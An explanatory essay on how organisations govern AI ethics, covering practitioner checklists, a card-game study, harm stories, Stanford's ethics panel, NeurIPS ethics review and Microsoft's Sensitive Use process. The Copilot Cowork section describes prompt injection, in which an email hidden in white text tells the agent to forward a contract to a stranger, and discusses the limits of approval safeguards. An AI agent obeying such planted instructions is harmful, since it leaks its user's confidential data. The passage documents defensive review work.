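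In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners because teams may misuse a list that does not reflect their needs. They concluded that the checklist could turn improvised habits into a regular process and strengthen the position of individuals who already raise fairness concerns. According to *Power and Play*, some of the practitioners feared that speaking up would damage their careers or get them "labeled a troublemaker". Probably the best argument for a checklist is that it lowers this personal risk, because someone who raises a question already on the list is only doing her job.

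A good checklist can also include a point that an inexperienced team would miss. *AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues) warns that checking each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to two of them. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and the ranking tool shortlists 50 older men, 30 younger men, 30 older women and 50 younger women. Men and women are shortlisted at the same rate (40%), and so are older and younger applicants. But only 30% of older women are shortlisted, compared with 50% of older men.

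Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that resources designed for every kind of AI system can lack the relevance or detail a team needs for its own product. Lists can also leave out wider concerns. A participant in *Power and Play* described her company's internal questionnaires as "more guided". They included questions such as whether a model uses protected demographic information, but less about the effects on society beyond the company's platform. Designing a checklist with practitioners is a good way to find out what they would use, but it can't show whether their products became fairer.

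### Concerns that people raised in a game but not at work

*Power and Play* studies what people say about AI when no checklist limits them. Its participants were twelve people in three teams at two companies, and four members of an activist group that campaigns on policing and prison technology. Every team had discussed AI ethics together before. Each team spent an hour and a half playing a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* One card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, and the players add cards with complications, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, then discuss what might happen. Afterwards, all but one of the players gave an individual interview comparing the game with discussions at work.

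At work, participants' license to critique depended heavily on what colleagues considered "in scope". Even a true concern could be out of scope because the team had neither the time nor the authority to deal with it. One participant recalled that when somebody raised the climate impact of large language models in a big team meeting, colleagues replied in effect that they had been told to use the models and were doing so. Engineers sometimes dismissed a problem as an "edge case" that would never happen. Discussions also tended to move quickly to technical fixes, which left little room to ask whether the company should build the product at all.

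The people present also mattered. One woman had heard that she was "too negative at work" and had begun to save her disagreements for the subjects she cared about most. Another, who was not an engineer, doubted herself when an engineer with 20 years at the company said something she thought was wrong.

The game removed some of these limits. One participant talked about worker exploitation and the surveillance software on company laptops, and said afterwards that she would not have done so with managers in the room. A card reading "random crashes" prompted another to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned this to them, even though they worked on physical systems and often discussed safety.

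But people spoke freely largely because no real product was at stake. One participant said that nothing he discussed in the game would affect his pay the next month. Another had found earlier ethics training effective when it used invented cases, but when the conversation turned to people's own projects, they became defensive because they did not want those projects to look bad. Participants also had no reliable way to turn a good conversation into a decision that somebody would act on. A company could make the game a compulsory step before release, but one player expected people to resist it if it became part of a compliance process.

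One team played with its manager present, and its members reported no such restraint. They worked on ethical reviews and may well have trusted one another. But there were only three of them, so the manager could easily have guessed who had given an unflattering answer.

*Power and Play* is sceptical that games lead directly to changes in products, but sees more promise in helping players discover who shares their concerns. One player said the session had shown her who her allies were. Another had thought some colleagues were uninterested in job losses, but heard them discuss wider questions. This could matter later, since a manager will find it harder to dismiss a concern raised by three people than by one. The study did not follow the teams long enough to find out whether anyone used these alliances.

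### Stories for developers who see no problem

The players in *Power and Play* already had some interest in AI ethics. Nahar and colleagues wanted to reach people like the data scientist who had said at once that there was nothing to discuss. They thought such people had heard so many reports of racial and gender bias that they no longer connected AI ethics with their own work. One developer of code-generation tools mentioned software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but called it a cliché and said it had nothing to do with them.

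That seems to conflict with the students who recognised Dieselgate and refused to build the cheating software. The difference is probably that their dilemma closely matched the story they knew, while a prison story does not obviously match a programming tool.

The researchers therefore had a language model write "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of harm caused by the participant's own system. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs detects that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps putting off its maintenance, until a disabled employee is trapped for hours. The researchers' software takes a description of the product, combines types of harm with people whom developers might overlook, prompts the model for less predictable versions, and selects the most severe. They also wanted the stories to be concrete, surprising and relevant.

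Recruitment was difficult because people uninterested in responsible AI do not volunteer for studies of it. The researchers therefore advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation in general and screened out people who expressed a strong interest in responsible AI. They got usable results from 29 practitioners, five of whom turned out to be committed to responsible AI despite the screening.

Each participant filled in two parts of a Microsoft impact-assessment template for a project of their own. Everyone did the first part without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave some people sticky stories and others ordinary ones. A language model had written the ordinary stories from a simple prompt, and they were about as long as the sticky ones.

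| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first part, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Categories of harm in the first part | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The people with sticky stories spent twice as long as the others on the second part and added more than four times as many new categories of harm. Both differences were statistically significant after the researchers allowed for experience, prior interest and performance on the first part. This is much stronger evidence than someone saying in an interview that a workshop was useful.

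The result is less dramatic when the two parts are combined. The sticky-story group began with fewer categories and so had more left to find. Over the whole session, they identified about 2.2 categories each, compared with 1.5 in the other group. The stories may also have supplied some of the answers, since the researchers used the same earlier classification of harms to generate the stories and to score the participants' lists. Time is an imperfect measure of thought, but the recordings support the researchers' interpretation. People given ordinary stories tended to skim them, and two left the second part blank, while those given sticky stories more often stopped to compare the story with their own product.

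Severe and surprising stories could also mislead. In the researchers' own check, 89% of the sticky stories were rated relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones, because some were too dramatic. A team that spends its afternoon on a dramatic but improbable failure may have less time for a dull but likely one, such as the biased sales records.

Participants had set aside about an hour and received a $35 gift card. No launch depended on how long they took, so they had very little to lose by looking harder for harms, whereas at work doing so might delay a release.

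Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, asking whether they had changed anything. Nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories mostly described specific steps, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or tightening the standards for labelling data. One of the six was the developer of code-generation tools, who had spent two minutes on the first part of the template and listed no harms. This developer now reported checking data for safety before training models on it. None of the three who had read ordinary stories described a completed change to a product.

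These are the only reports of changed products from any of the exercises tested here on working developers, and they come from nine people describing their own conduct. People who had done something were probably more likely to answer. A company that already requires impact assessments could run a better test by giving sticky stories to a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing what each half changed before launch.

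## Research reviews at Stanford and the NeurIPS conference

Funders and conferences have more influence over academic researchers than the codes, games and stories described so far, none of which could delay anyone's work. Researchers need a grant to start a project and a publication to get credit for it. Since 2020, an AI funder at Stanford University has withheld grants until researchers explain what harm their project might do to society and how they will reduce it. In the same year, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring submitted papers to discuss such harm, though researchers have done most of the work by the time they submit.

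### What research ethics boards leave out

American universities already had ethics boards, called institutional review boards, which can approve a study, refuse it or demand changes. According to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* on the new review, these boards consider only the effects on the individuals in the study. On its *Ethics & Society Review* page, Stanford University traces this focus to the history of medical experiments on vulnerable people. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs them, the boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

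Suppose a university team builds the job-ranking tool and tests it on volunteers. The board would check that the volunteers had agreed to take part and that the team kept their records safe. It would not ask who might lose a job offer once a company sold the software. If the team used only existing, anonymous records, the board might have nothing to review.

The restriction has a reasonable purpose, since almost any research could eventually hurt somebody, and a board that could halt a study over any imaginable consequence would have enormous power over what academics may study. Some boards consider risks to society anyway. Microsoft's research ethics programme, for instance, defines "human subjects" broadly enough to cover them.

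### From the statement to the grant money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) works alongside the ordinary review board. Its main partner is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI research across the university.

Applicants write a statement of about one page. Following the instructions in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, they describe each risk, give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to applying that principle in their own design. For example, employers might use a new sensing technology to watch their staff. The principle could be that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment could be that the software will run on each person's own device and keep the data there. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who designed and ran the process, report in *ESR*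 that they began to require commitments after early applicants named risks and then argued that these were unlikely.

HAI first chooses, on academic merit, the proposals it wants to fund, and sends only those to the ethics panel. The panelists come from a range of departments, including computer science, anthropology and medicine. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. Each writes comments and privately scores the level of concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the projects with the highest scores.

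All applicants receive the comments, which are anonymous so that criticism does not harm relations between colleagues. The panel recommends the less worrying projects for funding straight away. The other applicants have to reply, and one of the chairs handles the exchange until the panel is satisfied. Applicants attach their replies, with any new commitments, to the original statement. The exchange usually takes a week or two, then the panel makes its recommendation and HAI releases the money. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides.

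### A proposal for AI tutors

In one large proposal, six academics in computer science, education and psychology wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. They wrote in their statement that the tutors would help teachers do more, and would work alone only where no human teacher was available. The panel asked what in the design would make the software more useful as an aid than as a replacement, and whether the training data would reflect a wide range of students.

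It also asked what the software would learn to aim for. If the researchers rewarded the software for keeping students engaged over a long period, it might concentrate on the students most likely to stay. Suppose an extra hour of help for each student kept 10 in 100 from dropping out at one school, but only 4 in 100 at a poorer school. Software with a fixed number of hours to assign would give them all to the first school, even though nobody had told it to neglect poor students.

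The researchers agreed to design the tutors for a classroom with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups of students. A team member who specialised in education for marginalised communities would lead the work on representation. They had less to offer on the last question, replying that answering it was one of the aims of the research and promising to consult experts in educational equity throughout. The panel accepted this. Anyone could check whether the finished software was designed for a classroom with a teacher, but the researchers could keep their promise to consult experts without changing anything.

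The panel also accepted weaker commitments. One team wanted to measure stress at work without attaching anything intrusive to people, and recognised that oppressive employers might misuse the technology. The panel asked for specific design features to prevent this. The team described how it would protect the data, but not what should happen once a company sold the technology. The panel agreed to recommend the grant after the team promised to explain the importance of its privacy features in every paper, though employers who buy such a product are unlikely to read the papers.

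### The results at Stanford

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for further discussion of all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%), and eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed-grant researchers and found that 58% thought the process had influenced their project's design. The published percentages are consistent with 15 of 26 respondents, who came from 23 of the 35 projects. With so few respondents, the confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%.

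In interviews with 16 of the researchers, four could name something concrete that the review had changed. One of them was rethinking the whole research question, and thought a project on well-being in buildings might become a project on privacy, with buildings as one application. Six others expected the review to affect their work but were at too early a stage to say how. Five thought it had changed nothing. The last said the panel's points might have made a difference, but they concerned data the project had already collected.

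These conditions favoured a good result, because the people who ran the review also evaluated it, there was no comparison group, and a few researchers said they had applied to the programme partly because it included an ethics review. The written record is somewhat stronger evidence. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panel members raised a risk that the researchers' statement had left out, so the panel was at least giving the researchers new information.

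By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds, its organisers told the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). They reported that bias came up as a risk in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%, but gave no new figure for how many designs had changed.

The review is still a condition of funding. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the call for grants of up to $75,000, lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. Winners must send a final report on their findings, impact, future plans and publications. The call does not mention reporting on whether they kept their ethical commitments, although Bernstein and colleagues had planned to ask for yearly updates.

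### NeurIPS moves from statements to a checklist

The 2020 NeurIPS call for papers required every author to include a statement on the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The organisers could reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, according to an extract in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. But a poor statement would not by itself lead to rejection, and the extract includes nothing about committing to reduce a harm.

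Many authors wrote very short statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) found an average length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest were just "Not applicable". Statements averaged 117 words in theory papers and 211 in papers on the social aspects of machine learning, a sensible difference, since a theorem has fewer obvious ways to harm people than a face-recognition system. Length is a poor measure of quality, however, because a long statement can still be made up of sentences such as "this method could be misused", which would fit almost any paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes research on the statements and related ethics work, reports that authors varied in how they discussed harms and limitations.

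Authors also had little reason to put more effort into the statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed researchers about the new requirement. More than three-quarters of those who had submitted a paper believed that the statements counted for nothing, and almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would judge them.

According to the blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), the organisers also recruited 22 ethics reviewers and sent them 13 papers that had done well on technical grounds but that reviewers had flagged as ethically doubtful. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised them.

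In 2021 the conference introduced ethics guidelines and a checklist, and sent all flagged papers to ethics reviewers whether or not they were likely to get in. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, called the new process "educational, not prohibitive". Together with Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, and a further report by NeurIPS (2023), they provide these figures:

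| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Outcomes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track only) | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 8 accepted on ethical conditions, 1 rejected |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | Ethics chairs recommended rejecting 4 dataset papers or accepting them with conditions |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | None given |

(Luccioni and colleagues had earlier counted 500 flagged papers for 2022. In 2021 the conference also rejected a paper from its separate datasets track partly for ethical reasons.)

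Whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who read it. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on about 0.6 papers, so they were responding to something in the papers. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a 13% chance that the other did too.

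The ethics reviewers also disagreed. When two of them read the same flagged paper, both found no ethical issue about 35% of the time, and they disagreed another 26% of the time. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because they thought the presentation was bad. Others had failed to flag papers that generated faces or used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The organisers found these papers late, by searching for keywords.

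These problems make the totals hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023 the number of flagged papers in the datasets track fell only from 112 to 107, but submissions more than doubled, so the share flagged fell from 25% to 11%. The organisers took the lower share as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The papers may have improved, or reviewers may have become less inclined to flag them.

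Under the 2026 handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors must complete the checklist but need not include a separate section on broader impacts. Reviewers can flag a possible breach of the conference's Code of Ethics, which prohibits, among other things, research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Ethics reviewers then send comments to the authors and the other reviewers. They cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can do so in extreme cases. In a call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that when this happened in the past, the authors received detailed guidance and were invited to revise and resubmit.

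### Can researchers foresee the harm?

One engineer at Stanford told Bernstein and colleagues that reviewers should stop a project only if they can immediately show that people are being harmed, and that researchers otherwise need faith that their questions will lead to something good. Research does often get used in ways nobody expected. A mathematician who speeds up a general-purpose algorithm can hardly list everything people will do with it.

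But foreseeing a type of harm is easier than predicting a particular event. When bias comes up in 80% of projects, a researcher doesn't need unusual foresight to check for it, though the figure may be a little inflated because Stanford gives applicants a list of common risks to consider. In one project, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. After reading the examples in the instructions, they realised that somebody could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this wasn't enough because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. As a result, the ESR developed a framework for dealing with the misuse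 of AI in biomedicine.

A panel will still miss things, as Bernstein and colleagues accept, and its members may notice the same familiar risks as the researchers do. Several researchers had a different complaint. They could think of plenty of possible harms but did not know how much each one mattered. This seems to me the more serious complaint for a panel to answer. One researcher said the panel had mostly asked whether the team had thought of this or that, without indicating how serious the problem was.

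### The burden on reviewers

Ethics review also takes a lot of expert time. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to review up to five papers, with a main review period of two weeks in 2026. Bengio and colleagues found that reviewers often had to read a whole paper to judge whether its authors had dealt with an issue. In 2022 the organisers invited 328 people to review, and 128 agreed.

Much of this effort went to papers that did not need it. In 2022, reviewers had no space to explain a flag, and 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no category of concern. The organisers checked all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system in language research, describes the same problem with unexplained flags in its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*. In 2023, NeurIPS began requiring main-track reviewers to name at least one area of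 concern when they flagged a paper. It also recruited far more ethics reviewers, 396 in all.

Stanford's panel has fewer proposals to read. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that a first check by staff or junior researchers could halve the number that professors see. The applicants they interviewed did not want a shorter statement, though nearly all said they would not have time for a much more demanding process. One who had gone through several rounds called the last round "busy work" because the questions were never going to change the research.

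### What a review can change, early and late

If the job-ranking tool were a Stanford proposal, the panel could ask the team to choose a target other than past sales before anyone trained a model. A NeurIPS reviewer would see the same target after the team had finished its experiments, when there may be too little time to fix a problem. In 2021, the conference rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds. The chairs knew what the authors needed to do, but decided that the authors could not realistically do it before the deadline for the final version.

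Late review can still work while a paper's acceptance depends on it. NeurIPS accepted eight papers on ethical conditions in 2021, and all eight eventually received final acceptance. Once a conference rejects a paper, though, it has no further influence over the researchers, who can submit it elsewhere.

Nishi and colleagues studied what happens next at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which publishes all its submissions and reviews. They found later public versions of 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, and compared them with the original submissions. In 217 cases they saw no change related to the ethical concern, and in 153 the authors had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 papers (17%) had changes to their methods or procedures, such as removing details that identified people or adding safety tests.

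If flags at ICLR are as unreliable as those at NeurIPS, many of the other 83% of papers had nothing to fix. The sample also leaves out accepted papers, where reviewers had the most influence, and projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

The researchers also read 25 complete review histories and found a pattern that is harder to explain away. Authors often conceded part of an ethical criticism while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concession after the paper was rejected. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags and what they did about them. At present, an earlier concern can easily go unnoticed because NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews.

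Early review has the opposite weakness, because the panel sees a plan and has to trust the researchers to follow it. HAI could withhold part of each grant until the researchers show that they have followed the plan. This would take little work for commitments that are easy to check, such as designing for a classroom with a teacher.

Funders also influence what researchers are willing to admit. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out that funders often ask about a project's public benefits, which gives applicants little reason to mention its harms. The Stanford organisers urged the National Science Foundation to ask about both.

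A funder can influence only people who need its money, even if it asks the right questions. Bernstein and colleagues answer worries about academic freedom by noting that researchers can take a project to another funder. That option also lets a team avoid panel conditions it dislikes, and a company that pays for its own research never has to apply.

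## Microsoft: reviewing sensitive uses before release

Microsoft sells office software, cloud computing and a family of AI assistants called Copilot. It pays for its own AI work, so it has to review that work itself, and it has reviewed sensitive uses since 2019. Its latest yearly account, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), came out in September. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from Microsoft, though journalists have added to it in two cases.

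### From a short questionnaire to a full review

Before releasing a generative AI product or feature, a Microsoft employee answers a few factual questions about it. Software uses the answers to sort the release by risk, then directs the employee to the requirements that apply. Microsoft says this helps non-experts understand the risks and keeps the requirements in proportion to the launch. The company has also added quality checks in case the sorting goes wrong.

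Asking for facts is sensible because a question like "Can the software send emails?" is harder to dismiss than a general one about possible concerns. But a questionnaire, like any checklist, can miss problems its questions don't cover. For the job-ranking tool, it might well include a question about whether the software affects who gets a job, but probably not one about how an employer had assigned its sales districts.

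Under the requirements, a team must identify the risks, test for them, reduce them and document the result. Central staff help with the riskiest releases. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

Some releases also need a Sensitive Use review, in which the central Office of Responsible AI works through the case with the product team. A foreseeable use or misuse triggers this review if it could:

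- have a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as software that prioritises access to healthcare could
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a workplace safety alert system could if it failed
- restrict or undermine human rights, as computer vision in public spaces could if it limited people's right to assemble.

The ranking tool would meet the first condition. Misuse also counts, so a team cannot avoid review by describing only its intended customers.

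Each product group has "champions" who help colleagues apply the rules from day to day. They work with division-level leaders, who support a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council and hold oversight meetings every quarter.

Champions may hear about a problem as early as the design stage, but they belong to the groups whose launches they might delay. Microsoft does not disclose how many champions there are, how much of their time the role takes or who decides their bonuses. The council's leaders can presumably stop almost anything, but the council meets quarterly and Microsoft reviews nearly 50 generative AI releases a week, so the council depends on others to tell it which ones matter.

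It is also unclear who has the final say when the Office of Responsible AI and a product team disagree. Microsoft mostly describes Sensitive Use review as guidance, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* called it "hands-on counseling". But elsewhere the company describes central checks to confirm, before release, that a team has dealt with the risks.

### The rewritten Standard

The reviewers work from a rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote it in 2019, updated it in 2022, and later added requirements for generative AI and guidance on newer features such as memory. Over the past year, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild it.

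The new Developer Chapter covers AI models, the platforms on which customers build their own systems, and finished applications. Each has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means identifying the capabilities or uses that need extra checks. Other requirements apply only in certain scenarios. For example, teams that build chatbots for open-ended personal conversation must use techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds that systems with the greatest cyber capabilities face some of the strictest measures. This structure lets Microsoft change the rules for a new risk without rewriting the rest.

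The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, for its employees or in its websites and products. The team must first find out what the developer intended the application to do and where it performs badly. A use in a restricted category cannot go ahead, and a Sensitive Use goes to review. The team then assesses how people might use or misuse the application, reduces the risks, and records what risk remains and why the team is going ahead anyway. It must also plan for incidents, monitor the application after launch, and give the people overseeing it a way to override or halt it.

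Writing down the reason for going ahead is probably the most useful of these steps, because it records the decision so that someone can question it later. The ban on restricted uses is the clearest stopping rule in the process, since it does not depend on how persuasive a reviewer is.

Despite its name, the Deployer Chapter does not apply to Microsoft's customers, who are most of the deployers of its AI. It would apply if Microsoft bought the job-ranking tool to choose its own staff, while the Developer Chapter would apply if Microsoft developed the tool for sale. If an employer built the tool on Microsoft's cloud, the employer would have to follow Microsoft's terms of service and code of conduct, but its own managers would make most of the decisions that the Deployer Chapter covers.

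### How many reviews, and how many changes?

Microsoft gives these figures for its reviews and training:

| What Microsoft counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Use reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 |
| Generative AI product and feature reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 |
| Sensitive Use submissions | Since 2019 | More than 1,900 |
| Staff who completed the conduct course | Latest edition | 99% |
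| Attendees at more than 45 responsible-AI sessions | Since January 2026 | More than 4,000 |
| Engineers at workshops on threats to AI agents | Past year | More than 3,000 |

Almost a quarter of all Sensitive Use submissions since 2019 came in the latest year, so the programme has grown. Nearly 30% of that year's cases were custom systems for particular customers. More than 30% concerned agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. (In one passage Microsoft applies the 30% for agents to the 2,500 generative AI releases instead, which may be a mistake.)

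Microsoft does not report how many releases its reviewers refused, delayed or changed. Without those numbers, readers can tell little about the effect of the reviews from how many there were. Two companies could each truthfully report reviewing 450 sensitive uses, even if one approved every case as submitted and the other changed 200 and refused 10.

Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret. Stanford's panel refused nothing in its first year but still changed some projects. At Microsoft, some teams may drop a bad idea as soon as they read the three triggers, so there is no submission to count. A more informative measure would be how many products left review with conditions and how many met those conditions before launch. Microsoft's internal software already tracks risk assessments and compliance, so the company could probably count both.

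The training figures have the same limitation. The 99% is the completion rate for Microsoft's general course on business conduct, in which responsible AI is one of the most prominent topics. It doesn't measure whether anyone designed a product differently after taking the course. The 4,000 attendees may also include people counted more than once because they went to several sessions. The workshops on agents would be easier to evaluate, because Microsoft could compare how often testers find security flaws in products from teams that attended and teams that did not.

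### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 account. According to Microsoft's *Application card*, it can send emails, schedule meetings, create documents and manage files. Its ability to act for the user qualified it for a Sensitive Use review.

The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified several risks. A user might trick Cowork into ignoring its safeguards, or Cowork might produce harmful content or do a task badly. Cowork might also follow instructions that somebody has hidden in material it reads, which is called a cross-prompt injection attack. For example, an email from a supplier might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest contract to a stranger. The user would not see the instruction, but Cowork might follow it.

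Microsoft added several safeguards. Cowork treats outside material with caution and warns the user of suspected attacks. It can open only what the user could already open. It needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. In the example, the user would normally see a request to approve the email and could refuse.

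The exception could cause trouble if the user had told Cowork to answer all her suppliers and attach whatever they needed, because she might already have given permission for the email. Microsoft does not explain how Cowork decides whether a user has given permission. Approval also protects only people who read what they approve, and someone who has approved forty harmless emails may not read the next one carefully. Cowork can also open any confidential file its user can, and a senior manager may have access to many.

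The product team tested Cowork against these risks and found "a higher degree of resistance", but Microsoft gives no figures and doesn't say what the resistance was higher than. Microsoft released Cowork through Frontier, its early-access programme, in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The gradual release was meant to reveal problems while fewer people were exposed to them, though Microsoft doesn't describe any problems found this way.

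Cowork also will not evaluate an individual employee's performance or profile people by protected characteristics. Some employers would presumably pay for automatic staff evaluations, so Microsoft may have given up some sales. It is unclear whether the reviewers asked for this limit or the product team would have chosen it anyway.

### Products that Microsoft restricted

While testing its image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft found that the model sometimes drew children in response to prompts that didn't ask for them, such as one for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the safety filter more sensitive, although this also blocked some harmless pictures.

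The clearest example dates from June 2022, when Microsoft announced that it would retire features of its Face service that were meant to infer people's emotions, along with others that estimated attributes such as age and gender. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using the features. Customers who wanted facial recognition had to apply and explain what they would use it for. Microsoft made these changes to bring the service into line with the 2022 version of its Standard, so a written rule changed a product that customers were already paying for.

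The 2026 case studies are weaker evidence of the reviewers' power, because every product in them reached at least some customers. A company choosing its own examples has little reason to describe a product it abandoned after a bitter argument.

### The end of the Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's account also leaves out what happened to people doing this work when the company cut costs. Its Ethics and Society team helped product developers apply the company's broad AI principles. Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* reports that the team had shrunk from 30 people to seven by early 2023. 80 Level's *Microsoft Has Reportedly Laid Off the Entire Ethical AI Team* adds that most of the others had moved to different jobs in the company, and that an executive had told those remaining that the team was "evolving". Five months later, on 6 March 2023, Microsoft told the last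 seven on a Zoom call that it was disbanding the team as part of a round of 10,000 job cuts.

Current and former employees said the layoff left Microsoft with no dedicated team to connect its AI principles closely with product design, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. The company replied that over the previous six years it had expanded that office and added people in product teams who are dedicated to its AI principles.

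Both accounts could be true. Fifty people spread across product teams may get more done than seven on a central team, especially if they attend the design meetings. But, like the champions, they may also have less freedom to object. The statement gave no staff numbers. The later growth in Sensitive Use reviews doesn't settle this either, since a review can go ahead even if nobody helped the designers avoid the problem earlier.

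The layoff shows that product teams could lose their specialist advisers while the written principles and the central office stayed in place. An outsider reading only the principles would not have noticed any difference.

### The withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a joint investigation into Microsoft's work with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters relied on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent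 to about 200 million hours of audio, though it was impossible to tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft told the reporters that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians, and that allegations of its leaders' involvement were false.

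The company had already investigated its work for the Israeli military. In May, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. The investigators had interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

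Nine days after the newspaper investigation appeared, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, but it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

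Smith thanked the Guardian and noted that some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. That explains only part of the delay, because Microsoft's own records contained evidence about the storage, and some of the Guardian's evidence was in Microsoft documents. The May reviewers also had access to company documents but had no specific allegation to check against them.

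Stopping would have cost Microsoft money. +972 Magazine reports that in internal documents from 2023, the company expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. That is small for Microsoft as a whole but probably large for its sales office in Israel.

Continuing had also brought Microsoft protests and pressure from investors. In May an engineer interrupted a speech by Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and in July 60 investors demanded a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse its AI. In August protesters occupied Smith's office. The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel* reports that two of the four employees Microsoft fired had taken part in the sit-in. A spokesperson told CTech that the workers had committed "serious breaches of company policies and our code of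 conduct".

Staff protests, which have also put pressure on Google, did not by themselves persuade Microsoft to withdraw the services. The company acted seven weeks after the press supplied documents and a specific allegation. But the protests may have made that allegation much harder to ignore, and nobody knows what Microsoft would have done without them.

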